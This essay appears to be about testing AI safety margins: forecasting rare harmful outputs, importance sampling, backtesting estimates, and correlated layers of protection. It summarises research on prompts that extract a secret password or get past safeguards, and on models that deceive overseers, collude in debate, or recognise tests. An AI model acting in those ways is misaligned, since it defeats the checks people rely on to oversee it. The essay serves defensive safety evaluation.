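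Suppose a developer will release a model only if the riskiest of a million queries has less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the true chance is 5%. A forecast that is ten times too high gives 50%, and the developer rightly holds the model back. A forecast that is ten times too low gives 0.5%, and the developer releases a model that breaks the rule. Both errors are one order of magnitude, so averaging errors by their size in orders of magnitude counts them as equally bad.

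Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased forecast would be too low half the time. By that standard, being too low 34% of the time shows a slight lean towards caution. But 34% is high for a safety margin, because a 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time.

Choosing between models makes underestimating the risk more likely. If five candidate models are equally risky and each forecast has an independent 34% chance of being too low, there is an 87% chance that at least one is too low. A developer who releases the model with the lowest forecast will therefore usually rely on an underestimate.

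### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain when the line is likely to be too high or too low. They compare the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, and break the difference into

$$\text{forecast} - \text{highest score} \approx T + C - G,$$

where $T$ is noise, $C$ comes from curvature and $G$ from a rare kind of query that the test missed. A positive total is conservative. The formula also has a remainder, which is small for some tails but can be as large as the noise for others.

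The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten scores, it usually makes the forecast too high because of how the method places the scores on the graph. The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a probability of 1 in 1,001. Averaged on the logarithmic scale that the line uses, the highest score is about 1.8 times rarer than that, while the tenth-highest is only about 1.05 times rarer than its assigned probability. The line therefore overstates the chance of high scores and rises too fast when extended.

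Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. If the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, the highest scores climb more slowly than the line and $C$ is positive. If the tail is heavier, they climb faster and $C$ is negative.

The third term, $G$, can only make the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million easily gets past a model's safeguards. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line describes only the ordinary prompts, whose scores may be no guide to the dangerous ones.

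The $3/n$ limit is more reliable here. If the testers sampled from the deployment mix and saw no failures, the limit is three per million, far above the one per hundred million that these prompts could cause. But the limit is very loose, allowing 30,000 failures in a deployment that would have about a hundred. The line gives a more precise answer, but it depends on an assumption about queries that nobody has seen.

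Schwarzer and Niekum found that this assumption can fail on real queries. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and defined the risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and based each forecast on 44 prompts. For all eleven, the median forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no clear trend with model size. A tenfold safety margin would have covered the median error for only two models.

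Schwarzer and Niekum observed this failure of conservatism directly by comparing the forecast with measurements on the deployment prompts, but only for one mild behaviour and with very small tests. Jones and colleagues' queries may also have been easier to extrapolate from, since a single model wrote them all from the same instructions.

Whether a forecast is too high or too low can also depend on the size of the test. In a separate analysis of a similar offensive-word score, Schwarzer and Niekum kept deployment ten times larger than the test. The average forecast for the smallest Qwen3 model was too low with 1,000 test prompts, almost right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. For a different score, based on how low a probability the model assigned to a whole reply, the forecast went from too high to too low over the same range. In the largest setting, the simulated deployment used more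 prompts than the collection contained, so some must have been repeated, which limits how high its top score could go. Even so, a forecast that was too high at one test size did not reliably indicate that the forecast at the next size would be too high.

### Training a model to be predictable

If ordinary queries carry little information about dangerous ones, a better forecasting formula will not help much, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

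In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained some. Training reduced the squared error in forecasts of deployment failures by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than 6.

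In the other main experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid, and a few rare layouts were full of traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training to earn more reward. Factors of 14 and 60 in squared error mean that the typical error shrank by factors of about 4 and 8.

The training penalises forecasts that are too high as much as those that are too low, so it does not make them conservative. Some noise also remains even if the scores follow a perfect line. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a developer should start with an accurate forecast and add a margin deliberately, because an accidental bias towards caution varies from case to case.

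A model can become more predictable and less safe at the same time. To prevent this, the main method blocks the part of each update that would raise a risk score. In a trial run of the password game without this safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

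Training that improves forecasts may even make the model useless. In the first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, forecasts improved greatly, but the models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. They do not count these runs as successes. Gentler training cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

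There is also no guarantee for kinds of query that the training did not anticipate. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that deployment can differ very little from the test overall but enormously in the worst case. In their construction, a deployment of a billion queries has an extra kind of query that makes up two in a billion. The score that one query in a billion exceeds is about 21 in the test but can be 20 units higher in deployment, even though the KL divergence between the two is less than one ten-millionth of a nat. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a test resembles deployment in its extremes, just as it doesn't rule out rare, extreme rewards.

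### Making rare failures common enough to count

Testers can avoid extrapolating by making failures happen more often. In importance sampling, they draw queries from a riskier mix and weight each failure by the query's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose that one deployment query in 100,000 is of a risky kind, on which the model fails 10% of the time, and that it never fails otherwise. The overall failure rate is one in a million. If the risky kind makes up half of a 1,000-query test, the testers will see about 50 failures. Each has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, so the estimated rate is

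$$\frac{50 \times 0.00002}{1{,}000} = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million, which is correct. An ordinary test would need about a million queries to see a single failure.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a given token a model's top choice. They used three small language models and tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, and used 4.3 billion runs to find the true rates. Importance sampling was more accurate than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

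The method works only if the testers can find inputs that cause the failure. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose that half of all failures come from a kind of query that the riskier mix includes only once in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing that kind, and its estimate will then typically be half the true rate. The average is right only because the remaining 0.1% of tests give estimates that are far too high.

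Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found an extreme version of this in the same small models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated a rate of zero. The true rates were known and all were above zero, so this is another observed case of estimates that were not conservative.

Which method is best depends on how costly an underestimate would be. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

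$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

where a lower score is better. An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. With roughly equal penalties, their own new method came first or tied for first. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, it lost to one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, which was less accurate but tended to guess too high.

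Importance sampling also works on larger models. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled harmful answers from that version, and weighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and so far they have tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

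Their estimates also show that the probability of a harmful answer to one request can be a poor guide to the probability for similar requests. When they had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model, the probability often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but the chance was 19% with one of the rewordings.

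Schwarzer and Niekum raise the separate objection that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. The danger is small when only the testers read a chatbot's output, but it could be serious for an agent with access to real computers or money. Extrapolation has the advantage of needing no actual failures.

A search for failures can also give a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards harmful answers to a given prompt and add up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to those they find. If harm is judged correctly, the total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because any harmful answers they missed would only add to it. The total can prove that a model is too risky to release, but not that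 it is safe. For an upper bound, they still rely on random sampling. With no failures in $n$ answers, their 99% interval extends up to about $5.3/n$.

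## How can a safety margin be tested over its whole range?

A forecast of rare failures can be too high at one test size and too low at the next, so a single check tells testers little about a margin. They need to compare the estimate with a better measurement across all the conditions in which people will rely on it. The same procedure works for compute thresholds, KL budgets, reward models, capability cutoffs and failure forecasts:

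1. Write the margin as an inequality with a direction and a range.
2. List the variables that will move: model size, optimisation strength, amount of data, number of queries, time, and computation at use.
3. Measure the signed error at several values of each variable, and at combinations of them.
4. Fit the estimate on smaller or older systems, and use it to predict larger or newer ones whose results are already in hand.
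5. Look for a trend towards zero, and act before the crossover.

### Stating what has to hold

For an estimated risk $\hat R$ and a true risk $R$, the inequality might be

$$\hat R(x) \ge R(x) \quad \text{for at least 95\% of the operating points } x \text{ in the range } S.$$

For an estimate of value, the sign is reversed. The range $S$ has to include the conditions of intended use, which often lie outside the calibration regime. The percentage determines how many failures the testers should tolerate. A developer who leaves any of this unspecified can explain away almost any result.

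| Margin | What has to hold | Variables likely to move | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No model below the threshold can cause the harm | Date, distillation, computation at use | Tests of dangerous skills on models below the threshold |
| KL budget | A model trained up to the budget is at least as good as the reference policy | Size of the reward model, number of comparisons, training method | Fresh human ratings, or a larger reward model |
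| Reward model | A selected answer is worth at least its score | Optimisation strength, number of answers searched | Human ratings of the answers that training selected |
| Capability cutoff | The buffer exceeds the elicitation gap times the growth before the next test | Elicitation effort, number of attempts, time between tests | The same test, repeated later with better tools |
| Failure forecast | The forecast is at least as high as the worst failure probability in deployment | Number of queries, mix of users | Targeted sampling of the riskiest deployment queries |

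### Choosing the operating points

With six variables and three values of each, changing one variable at a time takes 13 measurements, including the starting point, while testing every combination takes $3^6 = 729$. But the IAEA warns nuclear analysts that changing one parameter at a time can mislead them, because the effects of several changes may offset each other or add up. For example, a sixfold capability buffer covers either a fivefold elicitation gap or fourfold growth, but not both at once, so testers who varied them separately would find that the buffer passed both tests.

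The IAEA's compromise is to vary only the parameters with the largest effects and to search for the values that leave the smallest margin. AI testers could use the 13 single-variable measurements to pick the three most influential variables, then test all 27 combinations of those. This can miss a variable that matters only in combination with another, so they should also test the case where all six variables are as unfavourable as they could plausibly be at the same time. They can leave out combinations that cannot occur.

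### Predicting results that are already known

A backtest checks an estimate against past results not used to fit it. If a margin has to hold at larger scales, testers should set aside the largest or newest systems for the test and fit the estimate to the rest. A random split would put large systems in both groups, so it would test only how well the estimate predicts results within the range of the data. A straight line fitted to a risk that curves upward with scale could pass that test and still underestimate the risk beyond that range.

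The jump in the backtest should also be as large as the one in real use. A developer who plans to extrapolate to a model with ten times the training compute learns more from past tenfold jumps than from a series of twofold ones.

Passing such a test is not enough if the margin is shrinking. In the example of the company with teams of AI agents, the estimate is 4 times the truth for two agents and twice the truth for four. If this ratio keeps halving with each doubling of the team, it will reach one at eight agents, which is exactly the crossover point. The company can work this out without testing any team larger than four, even though the signed error is still rising over that range. In general, if the ratio is now $m$ and shrinks by a factor of $s$ with each doubling, the margin will last for another

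$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln s} \text{ doublings.}$$

The prediction is exact here only because both the rule and the truth are powers of the team's size. Measurement error makes it much less precise. If each of the two ratios could be 20% too high or too low, the crossover could come anywhere between about 5 and 33 agents. A cautious company would plan for a crossover at five agents until it had measured more teams.

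### Counting failures in one direction

Average error is a poor summary of these tests because large overestimates can hide a few dangerous underestimates. With one-sided scoring, testers count every case where the true risk exceeds the estimate as a failure, and overestimates elsewhere don't offset it.

Bank regulators have long experience with such counts. Large banks calculate their value at risk, the loss that their trading should exceed on only 1% of days, and regulators check how often losses exceed it. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that Campbell (2005) reviews in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*. If a limit should fail with probability $\alpha$, and it fails $I$ times in $T$ tests, a share of $\hat\alpha = I/T$, the test statistic is

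$$2\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{T-I}\left(\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{I}\right].$$

It is zero when the observed share equals the promised one and grows as the two differ in either direction, so it also flags a limit that fails too rarely. Regulators penalise only limits that fail too often. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, a bank's model is in the green zone if it has up to four failures in 250 days. Five to nine failures put it in the amber zone, where the bank has to hold more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor raises the requirement further or may forbid the model. An accurate model would have at least five failures about 11% of the time and at least ten about 0.03% of the time.

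The same arithmetic works for an AI margin. Suppose that a limit should hold 95% of the time, and that it fails at 4 of 20 independent test points. The chance of at least that many failures, if the limit is sound, is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6%. This is good evidence against the limit. Three or more failures would be weaker evidence, with a chance of 7.5%.

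Passing is less informative, because a bad limit can often pass. A limit that fails 20% of the time, four times as often as promised, has only a 59% chance of failing at four or more of 20 points. With 40 points and an alarm at five failures, the chance of catching it rises to 92%. Banks have the same difficulty with far more data. Campbell gives Kupiec's figures for a bank that reports a loss level it should exceed on 1% of days but actually exceeds on 3%. A year of daily results, about 250 in all, reveals the error only 65% of the time, and two years about 90%. AI developers rarely have 250 comparable systems to test, and models from one family may share their errors, which would make the effective number even smaller.

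The position of the failures can matter more than their number. Suppose 2 of the 20 points fail. A sound limit would produce at least that many failures 26% of the time, so the count alone gives little reason for concern. But if size makes no difference, the chance that the two failures are the two largest systems is only 1 in 190. If those are the ones that fail, the most relevant record for a developer about to build a larger system is two failures out of two. With four failures, the chance that all of them are among the five largest systems is about 0.1%, again assuming size makes no difference.

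Similarly, Campbell points out that four large losses in a row may be a worse sign for a bank than eight spread over the period, although only the eight would raise its capital requirement. One test Campbell describes compares how often a failure follows another failure with how often it follows an ordinary day. AI testers can apply this test to results ordered by size or optimisation strength instead of date. They should decide in advance which pattern to look for, because anyone who searches for enough patterns will find one by chance.

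A simple count also treats narrow and enormous failures alike. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2020) studies tests that weight each failure by how improbable it was under the risk model. The weights can change a test's outcome. For example, a single result beyond a model's 99.9% limit has only a 2% chance of occurring among 20 points, so it is almost as strong a warning as four failures of the 95% limit.

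Two further bank rules would suit AI. The Basel Committee counts a day as a failure if the bank cannot produce the loss or the risk figure, which removes any incentive to withhold unfavourable results. It also requires each trading desk to check for omitted variables by comparing the daily profits and losses from its risk model with those the bank's main pricing system calculates for the same positions. If the correlation over 250 days is below 0.7, the desk may not use the model, even if its losses have stayed within the limit. An AI safety estimate could fail in the same way if it were high enough everywhere but unrelated to what makes some systems more dangerous than others.

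### When nobody can run the test

Some conditions are too dangerous, expensive or distant to test, so a developer needs an argument that covers them. The strongest is a proof that the safety margin holds for every case in a stated set, but such a proof doesn't show that the set includes everything that will happen. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls into eight steps. They find that "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to prove that systems meet a formal specification, covers only three of them. The missing steps include finding the hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with them all. They say that no accident in modern aircraft has resulted from failing to verify that a system meets its requirements. They attribute the failures that did occur to flaws in the requirements, as in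 the Boeing 737 crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

Nuclear engineers describe the set of events a plant must survive by the worst ones they consider credible, such as the largest plausible tsunami. These are called design-basis events, and a plant that survives them should survive all the milder ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same approach for AI, but acknowledge that events can vary in many ways and that listing enough of them may be difficult.

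An alternative is to keep the system within its tested range. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple external checks, called guards, that keep a system within a region known to be safe. Operators can protect a reactor core by monitoring a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without modelling everything inside it. The company with the agent teams could install a program that blocks a fifth agent from starting. It would then need evidence only for teams of up to four, plus evidence that nobody can bypass the program.

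Limiting the harm a failure can cause also means a developer needs to know less about how likely the failure is. If a purchasing agent can spend at most $500 a day, its expected daily loss is at most $500, no matter how wrong the estimate of its failure rate is. But the limit has to cover all copies together, because ten thousand agents with the same fault, each with its own $500 limit, could lose $5 million in a day.

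Finally, a developer with several estimates of the same risk can use the highest, which is too low only if all of them are. If three estimates each have a 34% chance of being too low and their errors are independent, the highest has only about a 4% chance of being too low. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance may still be 34%.

### Best estimates with stated uncertainty

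Nuclear analysts once dealt with uncertainty mainly by choosing unfavourable values throughout. The IAEA reports that they now rarely use this fully conservative approach, and does not recommend it where scientific knowledge is good. Cautious inputs can cancel each other out, and a conservative computer model can hide a physical effect or change the order in which events appear to happen. Analysts who rely on judgement also run a high risk of picking values that are not conservative. AI testers face the same risk when they treat a helpful-only model as the cautious choice. For example, Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 may have been weaker at science than the finished model.

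The newer approach combines a best estimate with a stated uncertainty. The IAEA's *Best Estimate Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2008) recommends it as one way to show that a plant has adequate margins. Analysts start with the most realistic model they have and give each important input a range and a probability distribution, based on experiments or plant records. They draw many random combinations of inputs, run the model on each, and compare the whole spread of results with the safety limit. They usually still make conservative assumptions about which safety systems will be working.

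The typical standard is 95% confidence that at least 95% of results meet the limit. One way to reach it is to run 59 random combinations without a failure, because a plant that met the limit in less than 95% of cases would pass all 59 with a probability below

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

The size of the margin depends heavily on whether the inputs vary together. In the dose calculation, three tenfold margins multiplied to 1,000. Suppose each input follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve, and ten times its best estimate is its 95% limit. If the inputs are independent, the 95% limit for their product is only 54 times the best estimate, since all three are unlikely to be that bad at once. If they always rise and fall together, the correct figure is 1,000. Analysts must therefore measure how the inputs vary together as well as their ranges.

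AI developers cannot always do this. The IAEA still accepts the fully conservative approach where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited, as they are in much of AI safety. Nuclear analysts often use best estimates for inputs with plenty of data and conservative values for the rest. A developer could similarly use a best estimate, based on millions of tests, for the share of ordinary queries that produce harmful answers, and a deliberately high value for what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model.

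### Margins that fail together

Developers often respond to doubts about one margin by adding another. If two layers of protection each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If the same cause can defeat both, they may fail together as often as 1% of the time, in which case the second layer adds no protection. If only a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, the joint rate is still about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the rate for independent failures.

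Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend this to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals.

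Three of the techniques that need the fewest resources share almost all their weaknesses: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three rely on judging an answer being easier than producing it, and each could fail if a model learned to deceive early in training. Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose deception but fails if the systems collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so collusion doesn't affect it, but a deceptive model might defeat it. Both could still fail if a model generalised dangerously from its training.

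Dung and Mai based this classification on reasoning and describe it as exploratory. They did not measure how often any two techniques fail together. Their practical advice holds regardless of the details, because a less reliable layer can add more safety than a better one that fails in the same cases as the existing layer. If the existing layer fails 1% of the time, adding a second with the same failures leaves the total failure rate at 1%, whereas adding an independent layer that fails 10% of the time reduces it to 0.1%.

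Developers can measure how much two layers' failures overlap by recording which cases defeat each layer. If the first layer fails on 100 of 10,000 attacks, they can run the second on those 100. If the second layer has a 1% failure rate overall and the two are independent, it should fail on about one of them. Ten failures would show a serious overlap. Developers need to repeat this test as models improve, since two filters that fail independently against today's attackers could fail together against a model clever enough to deceive both. Some techniques may work only up to a certain level of capability, as Dung and Mai note, so two margins with the same limit would share a crossover point.

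Using different kinds of protection helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can simply assume different components fail independently. They think diversity probably makes a system considerably safer but adds much less to the confidence developers can justify.

### When does a safety case expire?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses a definition from established practice, in which a safety case supports a claim about one application in one operating environment. Engineers develop the safety case from the start of a project and revise it until the system is retired. The paper criticises AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to deploy and a limited period afterwards. It argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence.

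The Safety Case Forum's nuclear guide supports a British regulatory principle that a safety case should identify its optimistic and uncertain parts as well as its strengths. Bloomfield and Rushby add a method for recording doubts, in which anyone can attach an objection to any step of the argument. The developers must refute the objection or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also includes a short statement telling users where and how they can safely use the system.

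A margin's range belongs in that statement, along with the events that end its validity. For the agent teams, it might say that the estimate covers two to four agents of a named version on a named type of job, and that it lapses if any of these happens:

- the company adds a fifth agent or retrains the model;
- the agents receive new tools or a different kind of work;
- the estimate falls below 1.5 times the measured number of failures;
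- two safeguards fail on the same job more often than independence predicts;
- six months pass without a new test.

The third condition gives a warning while the margin is still positive. How early the warning should come depends on how long people take to respond. If effective compute grows ninefold a year and a developer needs three months to strengthen its safeguards, growth alone will use up a factor of 1.7 in that time. A warning issued when the margin in effective compute has fallen to a factor of 1.5 would therefore be too late. Reviews of legal thresholds face the same problem of delay.

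The statement must also specify what happens when it lapses, or people will be tempted to keep using the old estimate while they argue about a new one. Under the Basel Committee's rules, for example, a trading desk whose losses exceed its 99% limit more than 12 times in a year must calculate its capital by a standard formula instead of its own model. An AI developer could similarly commit to returning to the last tested configuration until the new one passes.

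### What tests cannot reach

Developers can't test models larger than any that exist, and backtests show how well a method predicted past frontiers without guaranteeing the next prediction. But developers can limit how far each decision depends on extrapolation. If an estimate is now twice the true value, and that ratio has never shrunk by more than a factor of 1.3 in a past doubling of scale, the next doubling should leave a ratio of at least 1.5. The developer can then measure again before scaling further, much as drug trials increase doses gradually. This works only if the damage from a single step would be tolerable.

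Gradual steps are least reliable near what nuclear engineers call a cliff edge, where a small change in conditions abruptly changes the outcome. The Safety Case Forum gives the example of a tsunami slightly higher than the wall built to stop it. Measurements on either side of a cliff do not show where it is, and those taken before it may show no trend. To rule out a cliff, engineers need to understand what causes the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this understanding is largely missing for learned models, and therefore want external checks on them. They also argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that testing alone cannot make a system dependable.

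Small systems may also mislead people about large ones, as the concrete slabs show. For the American formula, the ratio of measured to predicted strength fell between depths of 110 and 450 mm. If engineers had extended that fall as a power of depth, they would have expected ratios of about 0.91 at 925 mm and 0.76 at 3,840 mm, but the tests gave 0.68 and 0.38. They would have been right to expect the formula to become unsafe, but their predicted ratio at the greatest depth would have been twice the measured one. If they had tested only slabs between 260 and 450 mm deep, where the ratio barely changed, they would have had no warning.

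Testers should also measure, for each quantity, how well small AI systems predict the behaviour of larger ones. In the gold-reward experiments, a curve chosen from searches of up to 1,000 answers predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Such a success provides little evidence about failures that only large models can have. For example, if a model is too weak to recognise a test, testers cannot learn from it how recognition will affect its successors' scores, however many copies they run.

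### The price of caution

A margin wide enough for every condition may be so expensive or limiting that nobody adopts it. Dung and Mai call this burden a safety tax. Their extreme example is a proposal to build nothing stronger than the AI systems of 2010. Such weak systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because the benefits of better systems are too great. They also doubt that private companies would pay for the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in their analysis, which are among the most expensive.

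Too much caution can also add to the danger. The Safety Case Forum points out that exaggerating the risk of an accident may lead to extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to radiation to prevent an accident that was never likely. It may also delay the dismantling of a hazardous plant. In another of the guide's examples, designers gave a tank of hot radioactive liquid enough cooling for the hottest liquid they expected. The tank became too cold, so operators shut down two of its four cooling coils. A later review found that a disused coil could have leaked and filled with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed out of the shielding when someone reopened the coil.

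Better analysis can sometimes replace expensive protection. In one case from the guide, specialists could not prove that a store of self-heating packages would release nothing if its ventilation failed. The safety team assumed a release and found that the store would need an additional fan with a separate electricity supply and a generator. A fuller calculation then showed that no release could reasonably occur.

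Developers can also focus their safeguards on the riskiest cases. When a few containers of waste are highly radioactive, the Safety Case Forum suggests treating the most radioactive 1% as a separate case with its own safeguards. If an AI company applied an expensive review to only the riskiest 1% of queries, the review would cost a hundredth as much as reviewing them all. The company would need a filter to find those queries, and the filter would need its own safety margin and test.

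Trimming caution can bias results if analysts do it only when a result is too high. When a calculated dose is slightly above a regulatory threshold, the guide recommends looking intensively for excessive conservatism to remove. When the dose is slightly below and the calculation is demonstrably conservative, the guide recommends using the result as it stands. Each recommendation is reasonable, but together they can lead analysts to scrutinize errors that made a result too high more than errors that made one too low, so more of the second kind will survive. Developers introduce the same bias when they re-examine a capability test only if a model scores above the cutoff. To avoid it, they should apply the same review to results on both sides of the cutoff and choose which results to review before seeing them.
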